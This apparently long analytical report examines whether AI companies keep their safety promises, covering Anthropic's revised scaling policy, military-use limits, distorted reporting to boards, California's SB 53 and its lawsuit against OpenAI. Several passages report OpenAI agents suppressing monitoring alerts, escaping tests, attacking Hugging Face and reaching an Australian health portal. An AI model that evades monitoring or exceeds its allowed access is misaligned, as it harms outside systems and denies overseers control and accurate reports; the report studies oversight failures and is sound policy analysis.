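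The promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. As GovAI explains, the second version widened the exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic promised to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. But the clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

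Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the language that implied a pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will go further if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It also turned its commitment to security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic had promised that once a model could fully replace one of its entry-level researchers, the company would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It dropped that threshold, and the one for automated research is now a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do.

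Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as the reason, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* repeats the remark. The policy also states that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

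In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) puts more weight on flaws in the old policy's design. Karnofsky led the rewrite and has a financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage to its president. He writes that Anthropic's leaders see a reasonable chance of reaching the next capability levels within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at those levels. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic.

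Staff therefore had reason to hope that no model would cross the threshold, and the same company decided whether one had. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Karnofsky describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. The pressure is still a serious argument against very strict promises, because people who apply a rule with a ruinous penalty have a reason to find that it doesn't apply.

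Karnofsky also doubts that one company's pause would persuade anyone else. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite extensive work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that paused because of such evidence would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

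Karnofsky does credit the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which he believes would not have happened without something like it. Engineers had to build filters into the products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities, but the policy gave them a common goal, and a senior officer met them regularly to coordinate the work. If Karnofsky is right, an explicit promise can overcome some differences in staff's incentives, at least when they think the goal is achievable. But he advised on the work, and he is unsure whether it deserved all the effort it received.

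Some readers thought that Anthropic had broken its word. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic recalled that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. The critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone. In his defence, he notes that his earlier writing discussed escape clauses and treated regulation, not voluntary pauses, as the goal.

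That defence makes it harder to present competition as a new discovery. METR had already asked, in the original post on such policies that Karnofsky quotes, what should happen if cautious developers slowed down while others rushed ahead. Karnofsky also says the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news. The lesson about pressure on risk assessments is more plausibly new, since Anthropic learned it by trying to run the policy.

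In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recounts. They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. They were right about the pause, but "easily" was an overstatement, because Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and the company kept safeguards that were already costing it money. Kaplan blamed rivals rather than investors, although investors would presumably mind if Anthropic fell behind.

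Leaders can sometimes get the same result by reinterpreting a promise. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, gives an example from xAI. In August 2025 the company set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on one honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI argued that its own framework was ambiguously worded, though two outside critics disagreed. OpenAI said certain safeguards for a model with "High" hacking ability were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

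### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold. Some of these pledges now depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

For the index, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, but its new score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the C+ boundary, so the drop means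 little.

The reviewers' comments are better evidence of retreat than the grades. Anthropic got a B- for its safety framework, the highest grade in that area, in the same edition that criticised it for undermining everyone's frameworks. Because reviewers grade against a fixed standard, a company can weaken the strongest promise in the industry and still come first. Reviewers also rely mainly on public documents and the companies' own survey answers, which the institute cannot verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, since anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

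Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers who let customers adapt their models and add their own safety controls. This objection to the grading is irrelevant to the other companies' pauses. When the previous edition came out in December 2025, Google DeepMind told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". xAI sent an apparently automatic reply: "Legacy media lies."

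Some leaders still say they favour a pause if everyone joins in. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these statements all depend on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify. In the January example, the pause costs $1 billion because the rival keeps working. If the rival stopped too, the pause would cost far less, so a chief executive could sincerely want a joint pause and still refuse to go first.

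### Limits on military use

Pressure to loosen limits on military use often comes from a government that wants to buy the technology. Google made the best-known promise of this kind in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would continue other work with armed forces.

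The pledge lasted until February 2025, when Google published new principles without a list of forbidden uses. They call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead AI development. But this competition was foreseeable, since China had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

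Anthropic kept two of its limits under much heavier pressure, refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on unrestricted use. Anthropic refused in the same week that it released version 3.0, and lost a contract worth up to $200 million. The government also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors.

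Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a supply-chain designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, published in July, still referred to a recent Pentagon ban on the company.

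What Anthropic stood to lose explains part of the difference between this limit and the pause. The contract was worth about 1 percent of a year's revenue, based on the nearly $20 billion Gallagher reports for that spring, whereas a long pause could have ended the company's place at the frontier. The limit was also easier to keep, because leaders only had to refuse. But the supply-chain label threatened far more than one contract, and Anthropic still did not give way. Its leaders may have cared more about these limits than about the pause, which Karnofsky no longer thought would make anyone safer.

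The limits still allow a great deal of military work. Reports linked Anthropic's technology to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. When journalists asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible role, he admitted that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a person had made the final decision. Leaders can refuse to sign a contract, but once they have supplied a model, they may depend on the customer to tell them how it is used.

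### Revision or abandonment

Three questions help tell an honest revision from an abandoned promise. The first is whether the leaders announced the change, because an oversight body can't object to something it hasn't heard about. The second is whether they could have foreseen the reason for the change when they made the promise. If so, people were entitled to think the promise covered it. The third is whether they replaced what they dropped with something that would prevent roughly the same conduct.

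| Promise | Announced? | Reason foreseeable? | Equal replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three-month interval between tests, changed in 2024 | Yes | Partly, since new tests often take longer than planned | Mostly, with a six-month interval |
| OpenAI's 20 percent of computing power | No, if Fortune's sources are right | Yes, since other teams were bound to want it too | No |
| Google's weapons pledge | Yes, through new principles | Yes | No, only general principles |
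| Anthropic's promise to pause | Yes | Competition was, but the pressure on risk assessments less so | No |

The last row is the most debatable. Anthropic replaced the pause with regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, which GovAI considers valuable. But these are weaker than the old promise, which would have stopped a release if kept, because a report can only make a release embarrassing. GovAI suggests stronger substitutes that would not depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on the safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. Anthropic's September 2026 pledge to admit embedded evaluators may strengthen the new commitments somewhat, depending on what the evaluators can see and publish.

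By this test, Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, though it did so openly. That does not make the decision wrong. GovAI thinks honestly dropping a commitment is better than keeping one that nobody will follow, and its researchers had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The test is more useful for judging how much to rely on Anthropic's next promise of the same kind.

The second question is the easiest to get wrong, because almost anything looks foreseeable afterwards. Leaders could help by stating prominently what would lead them to change a promise when they make it. Anthropic wrote down its exception for rivals, but fewer people would have relied on the pause if that exception had been on the first page.

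## Whether reports to boards and regulators stay accurate

A board or regulator can hold leaders to a safety promise only if it learns what staff did, and it usually learns this from someone else's report. At the hypothetical AI company that promised four weeks of testing, the training team delivered the final model late, so the testers had it for only nine days. The board might fail to find this out in five ways.

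| Kind of distortion | What happens at the invented company | Who knows about the nine days |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The report claims four weeks of tests on the final model | The author |
| Selective statement | The report truthfully says that the model crossed no threshold, and omits the nine days | The author |
| Late report | The board hears about the nine days a month after the release | The author, who waited |
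| Filtering | The testers tell their manager, who leaves it out, and the chief executive signs the report in good faith | The testers and their manager |
| Ignorance | Nobody notices that the tests ran mostly on an older version | Nobody |

The board sees the same reassuring report in nearly every case, but the remedy depends on why the report is wrong. A fine for lying may deter someone who knows the truth, but it does little about a chief executive who believes what she signs, unless fear of the fine leads her to ask more questions. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers a problem does not make the company discover it sooner, and it gives the company a small reason not to look.

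Several of these distortions have already come up. The Soviet Union's declarations about its biological laboratories were false. Richard Helms, the CIA director, thought his agency's poisons were gone because the truth had been filtered out before it reached him. Anthropic did not know for three months that its test machines were online. A single accusation can also cover several distortions, as when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

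### Bad news through five layers

Suppose that news of a problem has to pass through five people to reach the board, and that each passes on 90 percent of the bad news they receive. The board would hear about only 59 percent of the problems (0.9 to the fifth power), even though all five people could fairly describe themselves as candid. With three people instead of five, it would hear about 73 percent. For 90 percent to get through five people, each would have to pass on about 98 percent.

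This sum assumes that each person decides independently and that every piece of bad news has the same chance of getting through. Neither is likely in a real company. If all five people have the same idea of what the board would rather not hear, they will drop the same items. The first person then removes 10 problems out of 100, and the other four pass on the remaining 90. The board hears of 90 percent of the problems instead of 59 percent, but the missing ten are probably the ones that would have delayed a launch.

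People also soften bad news instead of dropping it. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle up to a thousand times lower than its engineers did. A little optimism at each level of an organisation can produce a gap that large. If each of five levels makes a risk sound four times smaller, it seems about a thousand times smaller by the time it reaches the top. Nothing suggests that NASA's figures diverged in exactly this way.

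A second route to the board helps if it is independent of the first. Two independent chains that each deliver 59 percent of reports would together deliver 83 percent. If members of both chains report to the same vice president, the second chain might add little.

Software can be a layer too, because an automatic alert is often the first bad news anyone receives. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Independence fails badly here because an agent that suppresses alerts has most reason to suppress the ones about itself. Staff would therefore learn little about how many alerts are missing by counting the ones that arrive.

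### Training the calendar had no room for

Sometimes a report is already untrue when it is first written, before anyone higher up filters it. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, two retired officers at the US Army War College, describes this problem in the Army. The Army requires every unit to complete a long list of training courses and to certify that it has done so. A 2002 War College study counted 297 days of required training a year for a company commander, who typically leads one or two hundred soldiers and had only 256 days available.

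An Army commander who did nothing but mandatory training could have completed only about 86 percent of it, but officers still certified that their units had met the requirements.

Wong and Gerras talked with dozens of officers of different ranks. Many first insisted that they did not lie, then described lying in milder terms, such as "checking the box" or giving headquarters what it wanted. In one account, squads chose their cleverest soldier to take an online course nine times so that every member had a certificate. Officers justified this by saying that the requirement was pointless or that they were protecting their soldiers' time. Wong and Gerras concluded that repeated false certification had left many officers "ethically numb", so that they no longer felt that signing something meant vouching for its truth.

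The study cannot show how common this was, because the researchers did not draw a random sample or compare certificates with training records, and people who agreed to discuss dishonesty may have had more experience of it than others. The count of 297 days was also more than a decade old by 2015. But if the count was right, some of the certificates had to be false, regardless of how accurately people remembered events.

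The officers higher up had often done the same job themselves, so they could guess that reports of full compliance were too good to be true. But they could not tell which training had been skipped, which they needed to know before sending a unit to war. Cutting the number of layers would not have helped, because a false certificate passes through every layer unchanged when nobody has a reason to stop good news.

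Wong and Gerras recommended that the Army impose fewer requirements and that senior leaders accept reports of less than full compliance. The same advice applies to AI companies. A safety framework that requires more tests than staff have time to run will produce either missed deadlines or false reports, and leaders decide which by how they treat the first person who admits to missing one. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished an evaluation three days late, which is a small sign that its staff could admit to a missed deadline. Its decision to lengthen the interval between tests also looks better given this advice, because staff have less reason to lie about following a rule when they can follow it.

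### What Boeing kept from the regulator

Whereas the Army officers were certifying routine training to their own superiors, Boeing was reporting to an outside regulator on an aircraft it badly wanted to sell. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down.

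Boeing first designed its MCAS software for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and gave it much more power over the tail. The change mattered to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) office that decides how much training pilots need. Boeing wanted that office to accept a short computer course instead of time in a simulator, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

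In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that deferred a fraud prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training office about the change. The office left MCAS out of its report, so airlines' manuals and courses left it out too. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines.

The case against one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, shows how hard it can be to distinguish a lie from ignorance. In November 2016 he saw in a simulator that MCAS was operating at low speed, and messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". By his account, he had until then believed the false information he was passing on. Prosecutors said he then knowingly hid the truth, while his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

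According to the 2021 agreement, Boeing had disclosed the change to the FAA officials who judge whether an aircraft is fit to fly, but not to those who decide on training. An oversight body can therefore receive information that doesn't reach the people in it who need it. A company that tells only one office can also truthfully say that it informed the regulator.

The House transportation committee, which investigated the crashes and reported in 2020, found that Boeing had also not given the FAA the result of a 2012 simulator test. In that test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged that the outcome would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds.

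In 2017, Boeing's engineers found that a warning light did not work on most of the new aircraft. The light was supposed to tell pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed. The engineers judged that the fault did not affect safety and scheduled a repair for 2020. Boeing told the FAA only after the first crash, more than a year after the discovery, and said that its own senior leaders had not known about the fault until then either. If so, the leaders and the FAA both learned late because the engineers thought the fault unimportant and had no reason to tell anyone above them.

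The FAA had tried to make up for its lack of staff and expertise by authorising Boeing employees to act on its behalf. They checked designs and approved documents, but Boeing paid them and decided on their promotion. In the multitask model their position was awkward, because Boeing could easily see when they delayed an approval, while the FAA would struggle to notice a question they chose not to ask.

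According to the House committee, Boeing staff worried in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and training, and proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. A whistleblower later gave the committee a 2016 survey of employees with this authority, in which 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

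Congress ordered an expert review of the arrangement that lets a unit within Boeing act for the FAA, and the panel reported in February 2024. It had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and interviewed more than 250 people. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Boeing's leaders had introduced safety programmes and described them in detail, but many employees could not explain what the programmes were for. Staff were also unsure which of several reporting systems to use and when, and some doubted that the systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit that acts for the FAA, which left managers with fewer ways to punish its members but did not remove them all.

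The panel measured attitudes and procedures, so it could not say how many facts were still getting lost. But its finding is a reason to be cautious about evidence from leaders, because executives who sincerely described their company's safety culture to a regulator would have described something their own staff did not recognise.

### What California requires developers to report

Several of Boeing's omissions would have been harder to defend under a law that punished misleading statements as well as false ones. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies such a rule to AI. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.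 A statement can be misleading because of what it leaves out, such as a report that mentions a passed test but omits that the test was run on an older model.

The law excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This seems fair to a chief executive who repeats what her staff told her, but it may also give a company whose managers filter out bad news a better defence than one whose leaders hear everything. The strength of that defence depends on how much a court decides a reasonable leader should have asked.

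Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

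As far as anyone has reported, the attack on Hugging Face physically injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. OpenAI could therefore argue that this law did not require it to report the attack, unless the agents' conduct counted as deceiving their developer. Large developers also send the same office summaries of internal risk, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries may not disclose such an attack either, because each company writes its own and can leave out an escape that it does not consider catastrophic.

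Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A frontier developer can gain far more than that by releasing a model. In the earlier example, the chief executive was $400 million better off for breaking her promise to pause, so it would take 400 maximum penalties to cancel out the benefit. An official finding that a company had misled the public might harm it more than the fine.

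### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an online portal of statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. Testimony about the case followed in October.

These dates show two delays with different causes. Between one and three months passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, and during that time even an honest employee could not have reported it. The company then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it made the discovery. It may have spent some of that time finding out what the agent had reached, which a company would want to know before contacting a foreign government, and some on internal approvals.

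California's 15-day limit is a rough standard for the second delay, although the law probably did not cover the case and would not have required OpenAI to notify Australia anyway. OpenAI would have met the limit if it made the discovery on or after 26 August. The first delay was probably longer, and only better monitoring could have shortened it.

Descriptions of what the agent reached also differ. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) calls the target a health statistics portal. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's claim that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data. California also refers to foreign government databases that store sensitive health information, apparently in reference to the same case. Someone who heard only one of these descriptions could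 easily mistake summary statistics, such as how many people saw a doctor in each state, for patients' medical records, or the reverse.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The case is largely about whether the company's public statements about safety matched what its staff were doing. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. Its claims are allegations made "based on information and belief", which means the state believes them but may not know them first-hand.

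California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models "under strict control and with constant oversight", and that it promised robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to keep models from breaking out. The state claims that in practice OpenAI removed safeguards during tests, used an environment it should have known was flawed, broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its security was too weak. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, adds that the state cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the state reads as calling for continuous and robust monitoring.

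OpenAI has conceded that its monitors did not cover the tests from which the agents escaped. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) puts the admission more sharply, reporting that the company had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The dispute will therefore probably be about what OpenAI's assurances meant. If OpenAI wrote that it monitored every test of a dangerous model, the statement was false, but if it wrote only that it monitored its models, and it did monitor most of them, the statement was selective rather than false.

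At one point the state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. These are different accusations, because a company can only ignore a sign that someone there has understood. OpenAI's own timeline offers some support for both, since on-call staff recognised the agents' message board in June, but the leaders who handled the outage in July apparently did not know about it. The information seems not to have been passed up to those leaders, which neither verb describes well. Elsewhere the state accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which is easier to defend because the company chose to run the tests without its usual filters.

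California, which is suing OpenAI, says the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to NPR, the state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

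That phrase might cover both an agent that posts a message on a website it should not have reached and one that takes over a server. Readers could therefore wrongly picture 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face. International Business Times UK points out that OpenAI reported the cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The total is also hard to interpret without the number of tests. Eighty losses of control in a thousand tests would suggest that OpenAI struggled to contain its models, while 80 in ten million would suggest rare failures that could still be serious. The state wants the details of each incident, which would clear up much of this uncertainty.

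OpenAI and the state disagree about whether the company has withheld those details. The attorney general's office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that it had served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September. The state says OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders describing some of the incidents, but refused to give detailed information about every incident it knows of. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* also reports the state's complaint that OpenAI did not answer its detailed questions.

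OpenAI denies stonewalling. Myrow reports that its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. He also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. In its statement to the Associated Press, the company listed the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

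Both sides could be describing the same events accurately. A company chooses what to put in a briefing, so OpenAI may have talked to the state often without answering the questions in the state's subpoena. A company may also have decent reasons to withhold records for a time, such as protecting the victims' security or disputing the breadth of a request, and only about seven weeks passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit. But the state already had the total of more than 80, and a count without details is close to a textbook example of a true but selective answer.

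The claim about severity is harder to assess. California disputes it by citing the Australian case, but one agent reaching a statistics portal is plausibly less severe than about 700 agents attacking a company for days. The stronger objection is that OpenAI judges severity from records outsiders have not seen.

NPR also reports an allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If the state can prove it, this would matter more to the accuracy of future reports than any single omission, because it would reduce the share of bad news passed on at every layer of the organisation.

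The front page of the complaint cites two older statutes, not Senate Bill 53. The Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act to end a public nuisance, which is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that testing dangerous models unsafely is a public nuisance because the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of testing that way.

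These laws may suit the state better than Senate Bill 53, which was written for AI. The state can win under the Unfair Competition Law by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, without proving that anyone intended to deceive or that the risk was catastrophic. That law also treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice, so the state could still use Senate Bill 53 indirectly. The public nuisance claim is less tested, since courts have mostly applied public nuisance to things like pollution and, more recently, lead paint and opioids.

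The penalties are lower per violation, at $2,500 for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control once against both defendants, the total would be $400,000. Misleading statements could produce a much larger sum, because a court may count each communication as a separate violation. In 2022, California courts ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $302 million under the state's consumer laws, after counting each of its misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company tests its models.

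International Business Times UK noted when the state filed these claims that no court had ruled on any of them. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could end the case before much of that becomes public. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records on Hugging Face, so the evidence should at least survive.

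### OpenAI's channel for reporting model incidents

OpenAI changed its public and internal reporting in September 2026, before California sued. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents to the public and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The same month it described a channel for employees to report incidents involving its models.

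Such a channel gives bad news a second route to leaders. Suppose 59 percent of problems reach leaders through the ordinary chain of managers, and employees report 30 percent through the channel. If a problem's chances of getting through the two routes are independent, leaders would hear about 71 percent. If employees use the channel only for problems that would have reached leaders through managers anyway, the figure stays at 59 percent. The gain therefore depends on whether employees use the channel to report problems their managers would rather keep quiet.

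In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, a report from the staff who had noticed the agents' message board could have helped, because it might have reached the leaders who handled the July outage. But the on-call staff had judged that the test did not need to stop, so they might not have thought they had an incident to report. OpenAI could reduce this problem by asking staff to apply its public standard internally and report what they notice even when they are unsure it matters.

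That would bring in many more reports, and whoever reads them becomes a new layer the reports must pass through. Overloaded readers may dismiss good warnings, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did with warnings about flawed training tasks. If a report could delay the projects of the people running the channel, they would also face the problem that Boeing's authorised employees faced.

Boeing's experience also suggests that staff need to know which reporting system to use and believe that using it is safe. California's allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up is unproven, but if many employees believe it, they will probably avoid the system regardless of its rules. Senate Bill 53 offers some help by requiring large developers to give staff who work on the gravest risks an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers and legal violations. Developers must also update these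 staff every month on their response and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

OpenAI could measure the channel's success by counting the serious problems that leaders first heard about through it. This is better than counting all reports, because that total rises both when staff become more candid and when more things go wrong. OpenAI could also check whether staff had already reported the incidents that outsiders discover. If staff had reported most of them, the channel is working and the problem lies with whoever received the reports. If staff had reported none, they either didn't know about the incidents or were afraid to report them.

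Even a perfect internal channel only delivers reports to OpenAI's leaders, who then decide what to tell the board, the public and the state. It can make a chief executive's statements better informed, but it can't ensure that they are complete. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it directly, which would bypass both managers and leaders, but an employee who does so takes a larger personal risk than one who fills in an internal form.

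## Whether outside evaluators can be independent of those they check

An outside evaluator can bypass the company's managers and tell a board or regulator what staff did. At the hypothetical company that promised four weeks of testing, an evaluator with the release logs could see in minutes that the testers had the final model for only nine days. But a company that invites an evaluator can decide not to invite her back.

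Her independence has six parts, and she can have some of them without the others.

- Who chooses the evaluator? A company with several to choose from may prefer the one whose last report was kindest.
- Who pays? An evaluator who lives on the company's fees has something to lose by annoying it.
- Who sets the scope? If the company asks only whether a model can help someone build a weapon, the evaluator won't report that staff skipped half of the other tests.
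- Who controls access? She can't assess a record she never sees.
- Who may publish? A finding that only the company's managers read does nothing for an oversight body.
- Does anyone recheck the work? Without a recheck, a careless or dishonest report can look just like a good one.

METR was only partly independent when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its standard policy is to take no payment for such work, but METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood this review to be about confidential details and changed none of its conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

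Limited access did more harm here than the approval clause. On 26 June, METR wrote that it was a reassuring sign that OpenAI had monitored its internal use of models extensively and shared the incidents it found. That day or the next, OpenAI's agents took administrator rights over an internal service during security tests that the company's monitors did not cover. METR had warned that outsiders could not confirm whether models were learning to evade monitoring without deep access to internal systems.

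### Why a supervisor may help to hide bad news

The economist Jean Tirole showed in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) that a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent may only give the agent someone to collude with. In the model, output depends on the agent's effort and on how easy the conditions are, but the principal sees only the output. When conditions are easy, the agent can do little work and claim that they were hard. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the conditions and otherwise learns nothing. She can hide proof but cannot forge it.

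An agent whose task was easy gains if the supervisor says she learned nothing. If he shares the gain with her, both are better off at the principal's expense. The principal can't accuse her of lying, because supervisors sometimes do learn nothing. Tirole's remedy is to reward the supervisor for reporting proof the agent wants hidden, and to make the reward too large for the agent to outbid. This costs the principal money, so a supervisor who might collude is worth less to the principal than one who never would.

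Suppose an evaluator proves that a model is dangerous, and hiding the proof would save the developer $20 million by avoiding a delay. If she hides it, she has a 10 percent chance of being found out, and discovery would cost her firm $15 million in lost reputation. Hiding it therefore costs her firm $1.5 million on average, and a further contract with a profit of $2 million would make it worthwhile. If rechecks raised the chance of discovery to 20 percent, the average cost would rise to $3 million and the contract would no longer be enough. But a developer with $20 million at stake could offer a bigger contract. Rechecks therefore work best alongside a limit on the favours a developer can offer, such as a ban on other business between the developer and the evaluator's firm.

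Evaluators can come under pressure without anyone proposing a corrupt deal, because for many of them the most valuable favour an AI developer can offer is another invitation. METR and Redwood Research took no money from OpenAI for their report on the Hugging Face attack. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it, according to a Reuters article carried by The Indian Express. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, since a less scrupulous evaluator would have felt it too and kept quiet.

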